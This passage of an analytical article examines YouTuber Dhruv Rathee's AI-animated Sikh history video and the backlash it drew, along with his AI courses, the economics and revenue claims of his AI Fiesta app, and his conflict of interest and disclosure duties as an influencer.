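Rathee had his own trouble with AI imagery in May 2025. On 18 May he uploaded "The Sikh Warrior Who Terrified the Mughals", a video of 24 minutes and 37 seconds, according to The Tribune's *The story behind Dhruv Rathee's AI visuals of Sikh gurus*. It consisted of AI-generated animation with Rathee in the foreground. The first half covered Guru Gobind Singh, the tenth Sikh Guru, from the Mughals' execution of his father to the wars in which he lost his four sons. The second half covered Banda Singh Bahadur, the follower who fought the Mughals after him.

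By Monday, three of the most important Sikh institutions had demanded its removal: the Akal Takht, the highest seat of worldly authority in Sikhism; the SGPC, the elected committee that runs many of the main Sikh temples; and the Shiromani Akali Dal, a Sikh political party in Punjab.

They mainly objected to any depiction of the Gurus, however accurate or respectful. Harjinder Singh Dhami, the SGPC's president, said that nobody may represent the Gurus, Guru Gobind Singh's sons or their families in human form or in films, according to The Week's *In soup for AI visuals of Sikh gurus Dhruv Rathee takes down* (2025). Giani Kuldeep Singh Gargaj, the acting head of the Akal Takht, extended the prohibition to Sikh martyrs.

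The critics also disputed the history. Sukhbir Singh Badal, the Akali Dal's leader, complained of a "misleading narrative" and a lack of respectful language. Amarjit Singh, a professor at Guru Nanak Dev University, gave examples in ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction*. The animation put plumes that only the Guru wore on the heads of the Panj Piare, the first five Sikhs he initiated. It showed the young Guru crying over his father's death, and it made the Sikh war flags green. The professor also said Rathee had muddled the order of events in Banda Singh Bahadur's life and had called the Sikh scripture a book, though Sikhs regard it as a living Guru.

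The third objection was to the use of AI itself. Babushahi's *SGPC slams YouTuber Dhruv Rathee over video on Sikh history, demands action* (2025) reports that Gurcharan Singh Grewal, the SGPC's general secretary, said Sikhs did not need AI-driven narratives to tell their history. Gargaj planned a meeting with technical experts to write a policy on AI animation. But none of these critics accused Rathee of impersonating a living person or passing the animation off as real footage, so it would be a mistake to call this a deepfake scandal.

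Dhami threatened legal action, and Delhi's Sikh temple committee complained to the police. Rathee took the video down that Monday. He said many people had liked it and wanted it to stay, but some viewers felt strongly that any animated depiction of the Gurus conflicted with their beliefs. He called the video an attempt to tell the stories of "our Indian heroes" in a new educational format. He said he did not want a political or religious controversy, and his statement did not address the alleged errors.

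The rule he broke is less settled than the reaction suggests. In 2003 the SGPC passed a resolution against actors playing the Gurus, but a sub-committee did not extend it to animation until 2019. The SGPC allowed an animated film about Guru Gobind Singh's four sons in 2014, and in 2016 it let government vans show the film across Punjab. Dharam Singh, who wrote an encyclopedia of Sikhism, told ThePrint that the committee had become too strict, although it had to respect the growing number of Sikhs who objected. He defended the ban on actors because an actor will later play other roles, a reason that hardly applies to a cartoon. Still, the SGPC tried to stop a partly animated film about the same four sons in 2022, so Rathee could have anticipated the objection.

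### Is it inconsistent?

The main thing wrong with a deepfake is that it deceives people about what someone said or did. Rathee is therefore not necessarily inconsistent when he condemns AI fakes but fills a history video with AI images, or uses an AI-generated tiger to advertise an AI course. The clones could have led viewers to believe that Rathee had endorsed Modi, whereas nobody could have mistaken the history video's animation for footage of Guru Gobind Singh, who died more than a century before photography was invented.

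Rathee was also open about using AI, since he advertised a workshop in the same video on AI tools for people who wanted to make similar videos. It is unclear whether the video carried YouTube's label for synthetic content, which would not have satisfied the Akal Takht anyway. He may not have needed the label, because YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI scenes since 2024 but exempts obvious animation.

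This answer addresses deception but not accuracy. A narrator who doesn't know the colour of a flag can leave it out, but a picture has to show some colour, and an image generator will supply one whether or not anybody has checked it. Viewers saw the green flags and the plumes presented as history, whoever chose them. Rathee could have republished a corrected version without the Gurus, or explained which criticisms were right. Either would have taught his audience that AI images can mislead even when they are openly artificial.

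The clones would be even better teaching material. Millions of Hindi speakers know his voice and face well, so he could play a clone beside a real clip and let them find the differences, then show them the old footage from Hashmi's gathering to make clear that AI isn't always involved. There is no sign that he has done so. Such a video would probably help his regular viewers most, though they already know that he doesn't admire Modi. The people most likely to believe the clones are those who follow the accounts that post them, and many of them would not believe Rathee if he said the clips were fake.

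## Warning about AI while selling AI courses and subscriptions

Rathee has sold AI training for as long as he has made videos about the dangers of AI. In July 2023, he invited viewers to join his AI course at a 41% discount, above his question about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. LunarCrush has copied the opening lines of his descriptions for six videos about AI, excluding the AI Fiesta launch video, and each description mentions one of his own AI products at or near the top.

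| Published | Video | Product in the opening lines |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Truth about Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT | ChatGPT course, code TAKE41 |
| December 2023 | Mystery of Q-Star | ChatGPT course, code AGI40 |
| February 2025 | Deepseek: China's New AI Model | AI chatbots course, code DEEP46 |
| March 2025 | Grok AI is Exposing Everyone | AI Masterclass |
| May 2025 | AI vs Humans | AI Masterclass |
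| December 2025 | The DARK Side of ChatGPT | AI Fiesta |

The discount code AGI40 looks worse than it is, because Rathee names his codes after whatever the video is about. He sold the same course with the code SRK40 under a video about a Shah Rukh Khan film, and with FLAT40 under one about people who think the Earth is flat. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Q* had supposedly brought closer, so he seems to be using a threat to humanity to sell a course, but he would probably have advertised it that week whatever the subject.

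The ChatGPT course has 10.5 hours of recorded lessons in Hindi with English subtitles, according to Dhruv Rathee Academy's *Master ChatGPT*. The AI Masterclass is a live online workshop. The session on 29 June 2025 sold out, and Dhruv Rathee Academy's *The AI Masterclass* promised to help people "stay ahead in the AI revolution". Rathee scheduled the third edition for 2 August 2026 at Rs 499, marked down from Rs 1,799. It was to cover more than 20 tools in three and a half hours, about ten minutes each. ThePrint's *Dhruv Rathee has an AI course* (2026) reports that in the advertisement he called out to an AI-generated tiger named Sheru, then promised to teach the tools "most important" for people's careers.

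### How AI Fiesta works

Rathee launched AI Fiesta on 17 August 2025 with Mohammad Hasan and Divyanshu Damani, who had earlier founded TagMango. TagMango helps online creators turn their audiences into businesses, and it handled the payments for the June Masterclass. In Outlook Business' *Dhruv Rathee on His New Start-Up 'AI Fiesta'*, Rathee said his team had been paying more than $100 a month for separate chatbots and had first built the app for its own use. According to StartupTalky's *AI Fiesta Hype*, he found that about 73% of the people who attended his AI course used only free versions of the tools.

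AI Fiesta sends each subscriber's question to other companies' models, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and shows the answers side by side. It does this through each company's API, which lets outside software use its models. Companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of a word long. AI Fiesta's subscribers pay a flat fee, but heavy users cost it more than light ones, so it needs to limit usage.

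At launch the subscription cost Rs 999 a month, or Rs 834 a month for people who paid for a year. Subscribers got access to six models and 400,000 tokens a month, or roughly 300,000 words. The models shared this allowance, so a subscriber who sent every question to all six had only about 50,000 words a month for each.

The offer has since become more generous. An AI Fiesta sales page, *Access 10+ Premium AI tools like Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, in one Subscription*, advertises a year for Rs 7,999, with 3 million tokens a month. Premium models use up the allowance four times as fast, and the company gives no refunds. Its home page, *World's Best AI Models & Tools. One Subscription*, lists more than 100 models, including image and video generators, which are the same general kind of tool that Rathee's opponents have used to clone him.

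### Three million dollars in 36 hours

Three days after the launch, the company announced that it had passed $3 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscription income projected over a year) and 20,000 paying users within 36 hours. The claim comes from a press release, which The Week published in full in *India's Top YouTube Creator Dhruv Rathee Teams Up with YC-Backed TagMango Founders* (2025), noting that it had not edited the text. Other outlets repeated the figure, apparently without checking it.

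The arithmetic is simple. Storyboard18's *Dhruv Rathee, TagMango founders launch AI Fiesta* (2025) converts Rs 1,700 to $20, which implies Rs 85 to the dollar. At that rate:

20,000 users × Rs 999 × 12 months = Rs 239.8 million, or about $2.8 million

20,000 users × Rs 834 × 12 months = Rs 200.2 million, or about $2.4 million

To reach $3 million, AI Fiesta would have needed about 21,300 subscribers on the monthly plan or 25,500 on the annual one. The press release says "20,000+", so the claim is possible. But the prices include India's 18% sales tax, GST. Without it, 20,000 subscribers would bring in between $2 million and $2.4 million. Rathee gave Outlook Business a lower count of "10-20k customers", and 10,000 would be worth at most $1.4 million a year, including tax. The company's figure is the right order of magnitude but probably too high.

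Even if the annualized revenue figure is exact, it shows only that someone as popular as Rathee can sell a lot of subscriptions in a day and a half. It counts a subscriber who paid for one month and then cancelled as twelve months of revenue. It also excludes what AI Fiesta pays the companies whose models it resells, so we can't tell from it whether the business made money. More recently, the company has claimed over a million users without saying how many pay.

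### Complaints about the product

Many people in the technology industry were unimpressed. Users on X called AI Fiesta a "college project", and others said it merely bundled other companies' work. Rathee replied that the idea was simple, that it had solved a problem for his team, and that he had never claimed a big innovation. This reply is hard to reconcile with his company's press release, which called the app "India's first AI super-app" and said it was "rewriting the rules".

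Reddit users called AI Fiesta a scam. *Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Unveils New AI Fiesta Startup* (Kanchwala, 2025) quotes a user who pointed out that all the models shared one pool of 400,000 tokens, so customers got "much less than it seems". This was a fair complaint. Rathee admitted to Outlook Business that he had not mentioned tokens in the launch video, and said the company had not yet set a limit. He then chose one by asking chatbots how many tokens an average person uses a month. Most answered 50,000 to 100,000, and the highest estimates were about 250,000, so he added a margin. AI Fiesta now puts average use at around 200,000. Rathee also said fewer than 1% of customers had exceeded the limit, but the service was less than a month old at the time.

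"Scam" is still too strong a word for an app that gave people the models it advertised. Some of the accusations were wrong, such as the claim on X that Google's Gemini runs on OpenAI's API.

The company's current advertising also deserves some scepticism. The company promises a saving of Rs 95,765 a year, assuming the customer would otherwise buy five separate subscriptions. Its home page advertises "up to 36 million words" of chat a year. This looks like a year's allowance at 3 million tokens a month, with tokens relabelled as words. By the company's own conversion, that allowance would be 27 million words, or under 7 million on premium models.

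In *Why Dhruv Rathee's unremarkable AI platform may still succeed*, published in the business publication The Morning Context, Sri found that the app wasn't innovative and that its token limit wasn't very generous. Sri thought it might still do well, because an audience can sometimes substitute for an original product in India's consumer technology market. The audience matters more here than the token limit, because Rathee built it by explaining the world to his viewers.

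### The conflict of interest

However good AI Fiesta is, Rathee has a conflict of interest when he talks about the dangers of AI, because fear of losing a job to AI helps sell AI training. AI Fiesta's offer page is addressed to everyone "Who Can't Afford to Fall Behind", and Rathee's competitors sell in the same way. The *Next Gen AI Masterclass* from BeerBiceps SkillHouse, another Indian creator's brand, tells people to use AI "to become irreplaceable".

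Other fears are bad for Rathee's business, which resells AI companies' models. A viewer who came to believe that those companies were building something nobody could control might want governments to slow them down. The most profitable message is therefore that AI will hurt people who ignore it and help people who learn to use it. Rathee told Outlook Business something very close to this when he compared AI to computers, which changed the job market without ending it, and said, "If you want a job, you'll need to know AI." He also said that AI Fiesta's target customers were mainly people who follow his channel, the same people he warns about AI.

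This kind of bias could affect only his choice of subjects, without him saying anything false. He can sell a course on job skills to a worried viewer, but no course would prevent human extinction, so he could have a financial reason to talk more about jobs.

Rathee has a good defence. People who are anxious about their jobs need new skills, especially young Indians whose first employers may expect them to know AI tools already. Many people who could never afford a training programme in English can afford a Hindi workshop for Rs 499. AI Fiesta also accepted UPI, India's instant payment system, at a time when most foreign AI services required a card. And teaching people to use AI is consistent with thinking it is both useful and dangerous, just as a driving instructor can teach people to drive and still talk about road deaths.

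The argument about access was stronger in August 2025 than it is now. Two days after the launch, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India for Rs 399 a month, less than half the price of AI Fiesta. Rathee called this a response to his product, although OpenAI had presumably started planning it before AI Fiesta launched. That November, OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of the plan. AI Fiesta is still useful to people who want to compare several models, but it is no longer an obvious bargain for someone who needs only one good chatbot.

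His defenders can also point out that he kept criticising chatbots after he started selling them. In the interview, he said that DeepSeek was biased towards the Chinese government and Grok towards Elon Musk. But his criticism was also an argument for subscribing to his product. He said the problem "works well for AI Fiesta" because users can compare answers and the biases cancel out.

The claim about cancelling out is also doubtful. It works only if the models are biased in different directions. Rathee said that his came from America, China, India and Europe, but five of the six at launch were American (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok) and one was Chinese (DeepSeek). His case for using several models to check a script is stronger. If ChatGPT finds five mistakes, Grok three and Gemini two, as in his example, together they find between five and ten.

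"The DARK Side of ChatGPT" is better evidence of his independence. It mainly warns that people who rely on AI stop thinking for themselves. That warning applies to AI Fiesta as much as to ChatGPT, and it could persuade a subscriber to cancel. Yet an advertisement saying "This AI will make you smarter" appears above his question about whether AI is making us mentally lazy.

### Before and after August 2025

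If selling subscriptions changed what Rathee says about AI, his statements should have become milder after the launch, and at first glance they did. He talked about extinction and made his Q* video in 2023. After the launch, he said AI was "not here to replace us" and assured people that he was not spreading "anti-AI panic".

But the change seems to have begun before AI Fiesta existed. In early 2025 he was already making videos about competition between China and America, Grok's political bias and whether machines can be creative. The news had moved on from the crisis at OpenAI, and his interests may have moved with it. He was also already selling a course beside the first of these videos, so there is no period before the conflict to compare with. His financial interest changed in kind in August 2025, because a course earns money once, whereas a subscription earns money for as long as people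 keep using AI.

His advertising changed more clearly than his opinions. LunarCrush's page lists 38 of his videos and shorts from 17 August 2025 to 13 February 2026, and 24 from the six months before that. Counting what appears in the opening lines of their descriptions gives this result:

| | 17 February to 16 August 2025 | 17 August 2025 to 13 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos and shorts listed | 24 | 38 |
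| Specifically promote an AI course, the Masterclass or AI Fiesta | 6 | 20 |
| Have only a routine link to the ChatGPT course | 4 | 7 |
| Mainly question AI's effects or reliability | 2 | 1 |

The share that promoted one of his AI products rose from a quarter to just over half. In the later period he promoted AI products in 20 videos. Only one video from that period examined a danger of AI, and it was among those 20. He advertised AI Fiesta under videos about the war in Sudan, a bombing in Delhi and the uprising in Nepal.

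The sample probably misses some promotions because LunarCrush favours popular posts and cuts descriptions short. Rathee could also have edited the descriptions after publication, and he may discuss AI in videos on other subjects, as he did in one on India's 2026 budget. Correcting for these weaknesses would probably not eliminate the twenty-to-one gap.

Someone who watched everything Rathee published that winter would have heard about AI mostly as something to buy. But the count doesn't show that money led him to talk less about AI risk, because he rarely made videos about it before the launch either.

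### What India's rules require

India requires influencers to disclose commercial interests like these to their audience. According to the Department of Consumer Affairs' *Centre releases guidelines for celebrities, influencers, and virtual influencers* (2023), disclosures must be "extremely hard to miss" and must cover any "material connection" with the advertiser, such as payment, free products, or a family or employment relationship. Part-ownership isn't among the department's examples, but it is a closer tie than most of them. It would also easily meet the advertising industry's own test, which covers any connection that may affect the credibility of what the influencer says, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Addendum to Advertising Standards Council of India (ASCI)'s Influencer Guidelines*.

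Rathee has always been open about his ownership. He announced AI Fiesta on his main channel in a video called "I'm Taking the Biggest Risk of My Career", he appears on its sales page, and newspapers describe him as a co-founder. His ownership of the courses is even clearer, because the links lead to a website with his name in the address.

A newcomer to the channel might still miss that Rathee co-owns AI Fiesta. In the part of the December 2025 video description that LunarCrush shows, he tells people to "Get AI Fiesta here" and doesn't mention his co-ownership. He may have disclosed it in the video or further down the description, so this isn't evidence that he broke the rules, and no regulator seems to have accused him of it.

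The rules also cover only endorsements. When Rathee tells viewers that AI will change their jobs without replacing them, he isn't endorsing a product, so he has no duty to mention that he sells one. He could still easily begin each video about AI by saying that he earns money when people use chatbots. Viewers could then take that into account whether he is reassuring or frightening them.
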